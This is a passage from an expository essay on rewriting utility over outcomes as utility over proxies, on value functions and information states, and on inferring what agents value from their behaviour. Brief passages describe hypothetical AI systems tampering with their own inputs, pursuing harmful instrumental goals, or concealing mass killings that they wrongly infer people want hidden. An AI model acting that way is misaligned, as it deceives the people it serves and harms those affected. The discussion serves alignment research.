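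The rewriting fails here because the forecast lets the grower's decisions depend on the weather. Anyone who knows that the first grower irrigated can infer that there will be no frost, which is information about the harvest that the soil does not contain. If nobody could foresee the frost, it would only halve the value of each soil state, to 4 for moist and 1 for dry, and the rewriting would still work.

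This is why the policy has to be the parameter. Suppose a third grower ignores the forecast and tosses a coin each year to decide whether to open the valve. In this grower's records, a good harvest follows moist soil 40% of the time, whether or not the valve was open. The soil therefore screens off the harvest from the decision under this policy, but we couldn't tell from these records that a grower who used the forecast would get a different result.

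Holmstrom extends the informativeness condition to a worker who learns something, z, before choosing how hard to work. The condition for ignoring y becomes

f(x, y, z; a) = g_a(x, z) h(x, y).

Given x, the signal y must then be unrelated to both what the worker saw and how hard the worker tried. The frost violates this condition when x is the soil, y is the harvest and z is the forecast.

Adding the forecast to the proxy fixes the problem. A utility function over soil and forecast can use the four values in the bottom row of the table, which correctly give 3.7 and 1.9. If the forecast were right only four times in five, the values would be 6.4 for moist soil and 1.6 for dry soil after a forecast of no frost, and 1.6 and 0.4 after a forecast of frost. The proxy would still work, because the grower can respond only to the forecast, not to the frost itself.

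The enlarged proxy includes something the grower cannot influence, which may seem odd for an object of preference. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this in their measure of goal-directedness. They note, for example, that if an agent receives an instruction as part of its input, one can fully appreciate how goal-directed it is only by including the instruction among the target variables. Likewise, the mouse's final position, which failed as a proxy on its own, would work if combined with the cheese's location.

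A faulty ranking does not always lead to a bad decision. A grower who preferred moist soil would irrigate every year, and this also has an expected utility of 3.7, because watering a doomed crop costs nothing in this example. If each irrigation costs 0.5, a grower who values the harvest irrigates only in frost-free years, for an expected utility of 3.45. A grower who values moist soil faces the same cost and benefit every year, so unless the two are equal, that grower irrigates either always or never. Measured by the harvest minus the cost of water, always irrigating is worth 3.2 and never irrigating is worth 1.9.

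### When the proxy is an effect of the outcome

A proxy can also come after the outcome. Suppose an absent landowner learns about the harvest only from a report that is right 90% of the time. The report is useful evidence, but by Bayes' theorem, the probability of a good harvest given a favourable report depends on how likely a good harvest was beforehand. After a favourable report, the probability of a good harvest is 0.96 if the grower always irrigates and 0.85 if the grower never does. The report is not sufficient, because the policy affects the second step of the inference, from report to harvest, as well as the first.

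The exception is a report that is never wrong. Anyone who reads it knows the harvest for certain, whatever the policy. If the report can be wrong at all, the conditional probability of the harvest given the report varies with the policy, provided that the policy can affect the harvest.

In this example, the agent's utility over harvests can be rewritten as utility over reports, even though the report is imperfect. If the agent values a favourable report at 11.25 and an unfavourable one at −1.25, the expected value of the report is 0.9 × 11.25 + 0.1 × (−1.25) = 10 after a good harvest and 0.1 × 11.25 + 0.9 × (−1.25) = 0 after a failed one. These are the original utilities of the two harvests, so every policy has the same expected utility as before. The report values are more extreme than the harvest utilities because they have to make up for the report's errors, so neither is the average utility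 of the harvests that go with that report. Sufficiency guarantees that a rewriting exists, but utility can also be rewritten over some proxies that aren't sufficient.

### Weaker conditions

Full sufficiency covers every utility function over the outcome. For a single utility function, it is enough that the average utility of the outcomes following each value of the proxy stays the same, even if the probabilities of those outcomes change.

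In the earlier example, one grower values good, fair and failed harvests at 10, 5 and 0, and the other values them at 11, 1 and 1. Moist soil gave these harvests with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so both growers valued it at 7. If irrigated soil still gives those probabilities but soil made moist by rain gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first grower values both at 7, because the extra fair harvests offset the loss of good ones. The second grower values the rain-moistened soil at only 6. Soil moisture is then no longer sufficient, and only the first grower's utility can be rewritten by averaging.

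An even weaker condition allows the new utility to be any function h of the proxy, not just an average of this kind, as long as E_π[h(S)] = E_π[U_T] for every policy, as in the harvest report example. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, use a condition of this form to predict the long-term effects of experiments on digital platforms. They are concerned that something unobserved may influence both the early measurement and the later outcome. On a streaming service, for example, people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions.

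A hidden common cause can prevent a proxy from screening off the action, even when the action works entirely through the proxy. In another field, it rains in half of all seasons, and rainy seasons are dull while the rest are bright. Irrigated soil is always moist, and other soil is moist only if it rains. On moist soil, the chance of a good harvest is 0.8 in a bright season and 0.6 in a dull one. Dry soil occurs only in bright seasons, and the chance is then 0.2. If the soil is moist although the valve was closed, it must have rained, so the season was dull and the chance of a good harvest is 0.6. If the valve was open, moist soil is equally likely in a bright or a dull season, so the chance is 0.7.

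Even so, valuing moist soil at 7 and dry soil at 1 gives the right answers. By either calculation, irrigating is worth 7 and not irrigating is worth 4. The harvest after dry soil is worth 2 on average, but that figure also reflects the bright weather that comes with dry soil in this field. An agent that used 2 would wrongly value not irrigating at 4.5.

With only two actions and two soil states, matching the expected utilities only requires solving two equations for two unknowns, so a third action is a better test. A drip line that moistens half of the fields left dry by the weather produces moist soil three quarters of the time and a good harvest with probability 0.55. The soil utilities give 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5, which again matches the expected utility over harvests. They match because dull weather lowers the chance of a good harvest by the same 0.2 on any soil. Bibaut and colleagues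 give a similar example, a model in which the hidden cause and the early measurement contribute additively to the outcome. If dull weather harmed crops more on moist soil than on dry, the match would not be guaranteed.

MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about pseudo-terminal goals assumes screening off, but its proof uses only the fact that each utility over T has a counterpart over S with the same expected utility under every policy. So in this field, an observer can still explain the grower's decisions at least as well with a utility over the soil as with one over the harvest.

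To choose between policies, we need a utility function that ranks them correctly, even if its expected utilities differ from the original ones. The landowner could give a favourable report a utility of 1 and an unfavourable one 0. Irrigating would then score 0.692 and not irrigating 0.404. Each score is 0.1 plus 0.08 times the expected utility of the harvest, so this simpler function ranks every policy correctly. If harvests could also be fair, a utility function over the two reports would not work for every landowner. For example, if a fair harvest gets a favourable report half the time, any such function puts a fair harvest exactly midway between a good and a failed one. No such function can therefore match the preferences of a landowner who regards a fair harvest as no better than a failed one.

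How easily a ranking stays correct depends on which actions are available. With the leaf fungus, the old soil utilities of 8 and 2 still rank irrigating and doing nothing correctly as long as fewer than about 49% of irrigated fields become infected. Suppose the drip line from the first example, worth 5.6, is also available and doesn't spread the fungus because it keeps the leaves dry. At an infection rate of 30%, irrigating is worth 5.2, so the drip line is the best choice, but the soil utilities still rank irrigating first.

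### An approximate version

Real proxies rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly. Suppose that, for every policy and every value of the proxy that can occur under it, the average utility of the outcome is within ε of U_S:

|E_π[U_T | s] − U_S(s)| ≤ ε.

The expected utility of a policy is the average of these conditional values over the values of S that the policy produces. If every term in an average is off by at most ε, so is the average itself:

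|E_π[U_T] − E_π[U_S]| ≤ ε.

Let π* be the best policy for the original utility and π′ the best for the proxy. Then

| | |
|---|---|
| E_π′[U_T] ≥ E_π′[U_S] − ε | U_S overstates the value of π′ by at most ε |
| ≥ E_π*[U_S] − ε | π′ is the best policy for U_S |
| ≥ E_π*[U_T] − 2ε | U_S understates the value of π* by at most ε |

An agent that optimises the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss approaches 2ε only if U_S is almost equal for the two policies, overstating one by nearly ε and understating the other by nearly ε. If U_S is higher for π′ by a margin m, the loss is at most 2ε − m. U_S therefore ranks any two policies correctly if it differs between them by more than 2ε.

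Suppose the fungus infects only a tenth of irrigated fields. Depending on the policy, moist soil is worth between 7.2 and 8, and dry soil between 1.8 and 2. Using the midpoints, 7.6 and 1.9, as the soil utilities gives an ε of 0.4, so an agent that uses them could lose at most 0.8. Under these utilities, irrigating is worth 7.03, the drip line 5.32 and doing nothing 3.61. The gaps are all larger than 0.8, so this ranking must be correct, and the true values of 6.66, 5.6 and 3.8 have the same order.

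The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the frost example without a cost for water, moist soil is worth between 2 and 6, depending on how the grower uses the forecast. The best single value is 4, which makes ε 2. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 4, but no policy is worth more than 3.7. The actual loss is zero, since irrigating every year happens to be one of the best policies.

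The derivation uses only the average error under each policy, so it allows U_S to be badly wrong about a value of the proxy that rarely occurs. But an agent that optimises U_S will look for policies that produce the values U_S rates most highly, and a value that is rare under ordinary policies may be common under the one it chooses. The average error therefore has to be small under that policy too. A new action that affects the outcome without going through the proxy would require a new estimate of ε.

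## Rewriting when the agent will decide again

In every example so far, the grower has finished deciding by the time the soil is moist or dry. Most agents act again before the outcome occurs, and their later actions affect the probability of T given S. Writing a utility over S then requires an assumption about what the agent will do next.

Suppose the grower inspects the soil a month after deciding about the valve, then either keeps the wheat or replants the field with millet, which grows best in dry ground. A good harvest of either crop is worth 10 and a failed one 0.

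| P(good harvest) | Keep the wheat | Replant with millet |
|---|---|---|
| Moist soil | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Dry soil | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Both the value of each soil state and the better choice at the first decision depend on the rule the grower will follow at the second.

| Rule for the second decision | Moist soil | Dry soil | Irrigate | Do not irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the wheat | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
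| Plant millet only if the soil is dry | 8 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Always plant millet | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Plant millet only if the soil is moist | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Two growers with the same utility over harvests can have different utilities over soil moisture because they will act differently later. A grower who will always keep the wheat prefers moist soil and should irrigate, while one who will switch to millet on dry soil prefers dry soil and should not.

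For any one of these rules, the one-step proof still works for the first decision if the second decision depends only on the soil, because we can treat the later rule as part of the environment. But a grower who had paid for irrigation might be reluctant to dig up the wheat afterwards. Dry soil would then be worth 2 after irrigation and 9 without it, so we couldn't assign it a single value.

### Value functions

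Dynamic programming works out which later rule to assume by starting from the last decision. It finds the best action in each state the agent might be in, and treats the expected utility of that action as the utility of arriving in the state. It then moves back one decision and does the same again. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the calculation at step t is

V_t(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) ].

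This is the Bellman equation, and V is the value function. The agent chooses the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected value of V_{t+1} at the next state s′. V_{t+1} is therefore a rewritten utility over the next state that stands in for all later rewards. In the grower's case, V is 8 for moist soil and 9 for dry soil (second row of the table), so the best first action is to leave the valve closed.

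The equation assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Once the current state is known, the agent's earlier decisions therefore give no further information about the future. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* about the reward-to-go, the total reward an agent can expect from some point onwards given everything that has happened so far. The reward-to-go depends on the agent's future policy but not on the policy it followed in the past.

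The value function gives the correct expected utility for fewer policies than the one-step rewriting did. With a single decision, the two utility functions gave every policy the same expected utility. Here, a grower who leaves the valve closed and then keeps the wheat whatever happens has an expected utility of 3.8, but using the soil values of 8 and 9 gives 8.7. The soil values rank the first actions correctly for a grower who will make the best second decision. The grower still needs the original utility over harvests to choose which crop to plant. If the seed merchant runs out of millet, the value of dry soil drops from 9 to 2 even though the soil hasn't changed.

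The calculation also assumes that the agent will later want to do what the plan requires. Cass (2008), in *Utility-Based Utility*, shows that this consistency doesn't depend on expected utility. Today's utility can be any function of today's consumption and the prospective utilities in each of tomorrow's possible states, provided that it increases strictly with each of those utilities. The best plan today then remains the best in whichever state arises, since a better plan for that state would have made the whole plan better. Expected utility is the special case in which today's utility is linear in the prospective utilities. A grower who expects to be too attached to the wheat to replant lacks this consistency and should value dry soil at 2.

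### When the agent cannot see the state

Suppose now that the grower has to choose a crop without seeing the soil. If b is the probability that the soil is moist, given everything the grower knows, the expected utilities are

wheat: 8b + 2(1 − b) = 2 + 6b

millet: 3b + 9(1 − b) = 9 − 6b.

Each of these is a reward over beliefs, found by averaging the reward over states. The value of holding belief b is the larger of the two. It falls from 9 at b = 0 to 5.5 at b = 7/12, where the crops are equally good, then rises to 8 at b = 1.

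The general model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent observes the state only imperfectly. The agent's belief state is the probability it assigns to each state, given all its past observations and actions. According to Subramanian and colleagues, researchers have known since Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) that a POMDP can be treated as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are these beliefs. After each action and observation, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief from the old one, so the agent can discard the rest of its history. The belief state is a sufficient statistic of the history for choosing actions.

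The quality of the grower's information can change the first decision as well as the second. The table compares a grower who sees the soil, one with a probe that is correct 90% of the time, and one who learns nothing before choosing a crop.

| Information before choosing a crop | Irrigate | Do not irrigate |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the soil | 8.10 | 8.70 |
| Reads the probe | 7.58 | 8.06 |
| Learns nothing | 7.40 | 7.20 |

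For example, a grower who irrigates has a 0.82 probability of reading "moist", after which the soil is almost certainly moist and the grower keeps the wheat. After a reading of "dry", the odds are even, so millet is worth 6 and wheat only 5. Without any information, irrigating becomes the better choice because it makes the soil more predictable. The soil values of 8 and 9 still favour leaving the valve closed, so a grower without information who relied on them would choose wrongly.

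A utility over beliefs does not reward self-deception, because the belief state takes account of the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the grower pours a jug of water over the probe and gets a reading of "moist". If the grower remembers doing this and knows its effect, they learn nothing from the reading and keep the same belief. An agent that ignored its own interference would be using something other than the belief state, and the equivalence would not cover it.

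The full belief state often contains more than the agent needs. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state z as any summary of the history h that satisfies two conditions for every action a:

E[R_t | h_t, a_t] = E[R_t | z_t, a_t]

P(z_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t).

The summary must predict the next reward and the summary's own next value. They prove that any such summary supports a dynamic program that gives the same values as one based on the whole history. The summary need not predict everything the agent will observe. If the grower's probe also had a screen that showed random numbers, the grower could leave them out of the summary. In one of their examples, an operator either runs a machine that gradually deteriorates, or stops and inspects it for a fee, after which the operator can repair or replace it. The operator only needs to know the machine's condition after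 the last inspection or repair and the time since then.

### Quadratic costs and the price of uncertainty

In one well-studied class of problems, an estimate of the state can replace the whole belief. Let the state x be a column of numbers, such as how far the moisture in each part of a field is from its ideal level, and let the cost be x′Qx. Here x′ is x written as a row, and the symmetric matrix Q specifies how much each deviation matters. If x is a single number, the cost is Qx².

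Let x̂ be the expected value of x given the history h, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty, which for a single number is the variance. Write x = x̂ + e, where e is the error in the estimate. Then

E[x′Qx | h] = x̂′Qx̂ + 2x̂′Q E[e | h] + E[e′Qe | h]

= x̂′Qx̂ + tr(QΣ).

The middle term is zero because the error has mean zero given the history. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(QΣ) is the expected cost of the error. For example, if Q is 1, the estimate is 3, and the variance is 4, the expected cost is 9 + 4 = 13.

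An agent that minimises the cost of the true state therefore minimises the cost of its estimate plus a penalty for uncertainty. If its actions do not affect Σ, the penalty is the same under every policy, so removing it does not change which policy is best. One can then describe the agent as minimising the cost of its estimate alone.

This is the case in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian model, in which the state responds linearly to actions, the noise follows a normal distribution and the costs are quadratic. For a single number, suppose that each action a and some random noise add to the state, x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t, and the agent then reads x_{t+1} through a noisy sensor. If the variance was Σ before the action, W is the variance of w and N is the variance of the sensor noise, the variance after the reading is

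(Σ + W)N / (Σ + W + N).

With Σ = 3, W = 1 and N = 4, the variance falls to 2 whatever the agent did and whatever the sensor showed. The action doesn't affect the variance because the agent knows the action's size, so the estimate and the true state move by the same amount. Subramanian and colleagues therefore list the estimate as an information state for this model. The Kalman filter, the standard method for updating such estimates, computes the new estimate at each step.

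The charge for variance matters once the agent can choose whether to gather information. Suppose the moisture deviation has mean 0 and variance 4, and a perfect measurement adds 1 to the grower's loss. After measuring, the grower can correct the deviation with no further loss, so the total loss is 1. Without measuring, the expected loss is 4, the variance. An agent that considered only the estimate would calculate a loss of 1 for measuring and 0 for not measuring, so it would not measure.

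If no correction is possible, a free measurement does not change expected utility for a grower who cares about the true moisture. It reduces the variance from 4 to 0, but the estimate becomes the true deviation, whose square averages 4, so the two effects cancel. An agent that ignored the variance would count only the increase in the squared estimate, and would give up as much as 4 units of utility to avoid the measurement.

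### Approximate information states

A summary that only roughly satisfies the two conditions can still be useful. Suppose the grower rounds the probability of moist soil to the nearest tenth before choosing a crop. The belief is then off by at most 0.05, and the expected utility of either crop is off by at most 0.3. At a belief of 0.55, which rounds up to 0.6, the grower keeps the wheat for an expected utility of 5.3, when millet would have given 5.7. The loss of 0.4 is within the 2ε bound of 0.6.

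Over many decisions, errors in predicting the summary's next value also matter. Subramanian and colleagues define an approximate information state by two tolerances. For every history and action, the predicted reward must be within ε_t of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next summary must be within a distance δ_t of the true distribution. They prove that the resulting values are off by at most α_t, where

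α_t = ε_t + ρ(V̂_{t+1}) δ_t + α_{t+1},

and α is zero after the last step. V̂ is the approximate value function. The factor ρ converts an error in probabilities into an error in value, and depends on how much V̂ varies and how one measures the distance between distributions. An agent that follows the approximate values loses at most 2α_t compared with the best policy from that point on.

The bound grows quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, and that the predicted reward and the predicted probability of any event involving the next summary are each off by at most 0.01. At each step, the error in probability adds at most 0.01 times the range of the remaining total reward to α. Over ten steps, α is at most 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the loss is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. Over a hundred steps, the bound on the loss is 101, which is uninformative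 because the loss cannot exceed 100.

The tolerances apply to every history and action, so the bound holds for any policy the agent chooses. However, the tolerances are hard to verify. Subramanian and colleagues propose learning the summary from data by minimising a weighted average of the squared errors, which does not guarantee small errors for every history. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for agents that plan for the worst case without assigning probabilities. The paper describes its reinforcement learning experiment as a toy problem.

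### Small worlds and induced preferences

Economists know the difficulty with the unseen soil from a debate about how much of the future a decision problem should include. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Leonard Savage, who invented Bayesian decision theory, called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them.

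A grower who treats moist soil as a final result simplifies the decision problem by leaving out the harvest. This is harmless if the grower assigns moist soil its rewritten utility, which a value function calculates by taking every later decision into account. But a value function can assign a fixed value to each soil state only if the grower will know the state when making the next decision.

In a simpler case, a grower's water allowance for the season (S) will be high or low, and the grower can choose between water schemes that differ in q, the probability of a high allowance. The grower must choose one of two planting plans before learning the allowance. Plan 1 is worth 10 if the allowance is high and 0 if it is low. Plan 2 is worth 6 either way. The table compares this grower with one who can choose a plan after learning the allowance.

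| Probability of a high allowance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the grower plans before the announcement | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Value if the grower plans after the announcement | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

An allowance that is sure to be high is worth 10 and one that is sure to be low is worth 6, so an even lottery between them is worth 8 on average. This is correct for a grower who can wait to see the allowance, then choose plan 1 if it is high and plan 2 if it is low. A grower who must choose before seeing it gets only 6 from the lottery, by choosing plan 2, because plan 1 is worth 5 on average.

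The grower who cannot wait maximises expected utility over final payoffs, but no expected utility over S can represent this grower's preferences. The grower prefers a certain high allowance to a certain low one, but is indifferent between a certain low allowance and an even lottery between the two. Any expected utility over allowances that ranked high above low would also rank the lottery above low.

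Screening off fails here because the choice of scheme affects the payoff through both the allowance and the plan the grower adopts, since the grower knows the odds under each scheme. One fix is to include the plan in the proxy, with values of 10 or 0 under plan 1, depending on the allowance, and 6 under plan 2. Another is to use a utility over beliefs, equal to the larger of 10q and 6.

Preferences like this grower's are called induced preferences because they come from a later choice. *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) and *Temporal Risk and the Nature of Induced Preferences* (Machina, 1984) analyse them. The grower would give up as much as 2 units of utility to hear the result of an even lottery before planting, even though an early announcement makes a high allowance no more likely. Someone who saw only the grower's choices between lotteries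 and announcement dates might think the grower values early news for its own sake. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for agents that care about when uncertainty resolves, and whose choices no single utility function over payoffs can represent.

When an agent's later choice is unobserved, it is hard to tell whether she wants early news because it helps her make that choice or because she dislikes suspense. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, prove that, under their axioms, any preference for early news can be represented as if the agent takes an unobserved action before the remaining uncertainty resolves. In one example, a student prefers school b to school a wherever she lives, but wants to know which school she will attend before she buys a house. An economist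 who didn't know about the house might think she simply dislikes suspense.

Ergin and Sarver also consider a student who finds it hard to compare the schools and wants to know which ones are open to her before she puts effort into ranking them. Running the same school assignment earlier would help the house buyer choose the right neighbourhood, but it would not help this student, who would still have to rank the schools before knowing which were available.

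## What behaviour reveals about which variable an agent values

The student who wants early news presumably knows why, even if an economist can't work it out from her choices. People also want things they will never be able to check. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You want your name to be on the plaque, but you only observe a receipt, so you might never find out if they left it off.

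### Values over latent variables

A latent variable is a variable in an agent's model of the world that the agent has to infer rather than observe. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. Our eyes receive light, but we care about trees, cars and other people. We also care about their actual state, not our estimate of it, so someone who wants their friends to be happy does not get what they want by being tricked into believing it.

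The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. Wentworth thinks that "tree" probably has a counterpart, because trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and any observer can learn something about other trees by studying one. The happiness of ghosts probably has no counterpart, although somebody can value it. He considers the problem the main conceptual obstacle to building AI systems that do what people want.

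A comment beneath the post applies the rewriting to this case. Let O be everything the agent observes, A its actions and L the latent variables. Averaging over L gives a new utility function,

U′(o, a) = Σ_l P(l | o, a) U(o, a, l),

that involves only observations and actions. Here screening off comes for free. The policy affects the joint probability of O, A and L only through the chance of each action given what the agent has observed so far, and those chances do not involve L. By the Fisher–Neyman theorem, O and A together are therefore sufficient for the policy, as long as O includes everything the agent responds to. U and U′ give every policy the same expected utility.

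Suppose the grower sells the farm every summer and never learns how the crop did. A utility over the valve and the look of the soil then explains the grower's choices as well as a utility over harvests does. Both functions assign the same value to everything the grower could do, so an observer who watches only this environment cannot tell which one the grower has, however long they watch.

The two utilities can still differ, because U′ contains the probabilities P(l | o, a) and so fits only the environment those probabilities describe. If they change, an agent that values L and learns of the change will act on a new U′, while an agent that valued observations and actions all along will keep the old one. The comment draws on another post, *Locality of goals*, which classifies goals by how far from a system one must look to check them. A system with a goal about its own input might tamper with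 that input, while one with a goal about the environment might pursue harmful instrumental goals or destroy things its goal leaves out.

Behaviour also gives no evidence of how much an agent values variables it cannot affect. If a utility function is a sum f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) and the agent's actions influence only X₃, the first two terms are the same whatever it does. Wentworth's example is the happiness of people he will never meet. He values it, but his choices can't show how much. Unlike the ambiguity created by rewriting the utility function, this one doesn't involve proxies, and it would go away if he gained some influence over those people's lives.

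### Why a helper needs to know

The difference between U and U′ matters most to someone who acts on the agent's behalf, because a helper usually has options the agent lacks. For example, a hired hand who believes the grower wants moist soil will never suggest fertiliser.

Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Few of the pictures show mass graves, and those that do are mostly of news broadcasts. People rank the worlds in those pictures low but overlook the killings in the other worlds. The system concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. This conclusion fits the rankings, which depend only on what people notice, but a system that acted on it would hide mass killings instead of preventing them.

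People could rank the system's actions directly, without pictures, but the difficulty would remain because they would have to predict what each action leads to. Some actions might not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

A reviewer on the same page suggests how an agent could keep its utility function when its model of the world changes. The agent keeps a simple model and assigns a reward r to each of its states. Each more detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its states to those of the simple model, and the reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). A soil scientist might describe the field by its water content at twenty depths, and ι would specify which of these profiles count as moist. The reviewer also says that a helper with the same utility and beliefs as the agent can do better than the agent only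 if it has different observations or actions. This is the situation in which U and U′ can lead to different choices.

### Changing the mechanisms

If an agent's behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish two utilities, an experimenter can try changing the environment. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds a requirement of this kind into its definition of an agent. The paper notes that any variable in a causal model behaves like an agent with a constant utility function, since every choice is then equally good. This description fits any behaviour, so it yields no informative predictions. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the mechanisms around it.

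A mechanism is the rule that determines a variable from its parents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents each mechanism by a separate variable. In the grower's case, one mechanism variable holds the chances of moist soil with and without irrigation, a second holds the chances of a good harvest on moist and dry soil, and a third holds the grower's policy. An arrow from one of the first two to the policy means the grower would choose differently if that mechanism changed.

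"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice that stands between two squares and chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. A mouse that knows about the change will turn left if an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slips the opposite way. The mouse's policy therefore responds to the mechanisms for both its position and the cheese.

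Kenton and colleagues test whether the mouse values one of these variables for its own sake by cutting that variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's mechanism.

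One could tell the grower that a contractor will plough up the crop whatever the state of the soil, and then replumb the valve so that opening it drains the field. A grower who wants moist soil for its own sake will keep the valve closed, while one who wanted it only for the harvest will have no reason to care about the valve.

The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model contains the valve and the soil but omits the harvest, it has no link downstream of the soil to cut, and the procedure will label soil moisture as the grower's utility. This substitution is possible because utility over the harvest can be rewritten as utility over soil moisture.

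Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change of mechanism and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must also be able to replace each mechanism with any deterministic function.

### Three growers and one changed link

Suppose a merchant supplies a new wheat whose chance of a good harvest is 0.2 on moist soil and 0.8 on dry soil, the reverse of the old wheat's. Anna values the harvest and knows which wheat she has. Bruno also values the harvest but believes all wheat is alike. Clara values moist soil. All three irrigate the old wheat.

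The last two columns of the table give each grower's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a utility over a variable predicts their choices. The values are for the case where each wheat arrives in half of all seasons.

| Grower | Old wheat | New wheat | MEG over the soil | MEG over the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: values the harvest, knows the wheat | Irrigates | Does not irrigate | 0 | 0.69 |
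| Bruno: values the harvest, has outdated beliefs | Irrigates | Irrigates | 0.69 | 0 |
| Clara: values moist soil | Irrigates | Irrigates | 0.69 | 0 |

Only Anna adapts. Her change of policy is good evidence that she doesn't value soil moisture alone, but it doesn't prove that she values the harvest, since she might care about the straw or the price of the farm. Bruno's failure to adapt is much weaker evidence about what he values. He matches Clara on every measure in the table, but an observer who concluded that he values wet soil would be wrong.

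An experimenter can distinguish Bruno from Clara by telling them both about the new wheat, after which Bruno behaves like Anna and Clara carries on as before. This test requires the experimenter to control what the agent knows. Kenton and colleagues make this explicit by distinguishing changes made before an agent selects its policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which it can't. If the mouse on the ice plays the same game repeatedly, it has time to learn from a lasting change to the ice, but not from a change in a single round.

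An agent that is unsure about the link also reveals something about what it values by how much it would give up to learn the link. Suppose Bruno thinks the two kinds of wheat are equally likely. Without a label on the sack, irrigating and not irrigating are each worth 5 to him. With a label, he can irrigate the old wheat for a utility of 7.4 and leave the new wheat dry for 6.2, an average of 6.8. He would therefore give up as much as 1.8 units of utility for a label, while Clara would give up nothing. This test needs no announcement, but it doesn't work if Bruno is certain he is right.

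Limited ability can mislead an observer in the same way as ignorance. A grower who knows about the new wheat but can't work out what it implies for the valve will also keep irrigating. One remedy Rajcic and Søgaard mention is to estimate a system's capabilities separately and then compare its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow.

Many artificial systems cannot adapt once their training has finished. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. By their definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built something else. They treat most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, in the same way, since only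 retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Changing the link and retraining such a system shows what the training process selects for, but not which variable the original policy would have pursued if it could have taken the change into account.

### Fitting a utility in CliffWorld

Even an observer who knows that a policy is optimal can infer a utility narrower than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues show this experimentally in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also carries it one square up. It receives +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

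MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for each size. They then measured how well two utility functions predicted the policy's moves: the true reward, and the best-fitting utility over positions that they could find by training a small neural network. Scores are much higher than for a single decision because they add up over many moves.

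| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal includes more squares, more policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims at that goal. The optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's moves better than the reward for which the policy is optimal.

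Suppose a mouse faces four doors and always takes the first. If there is cheese behind k of the doors, including the first, the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse picks among those k at random, so the MEG for cheese is log(4/k). This is 1.39 for one door, 0.69 for two, 0.29 for three and 0 for four. A utility that rewards only the first door scores 1.39 whatever k is. But the mouse may have no preference between the doors with cheese and simply have a habit of taking the first.

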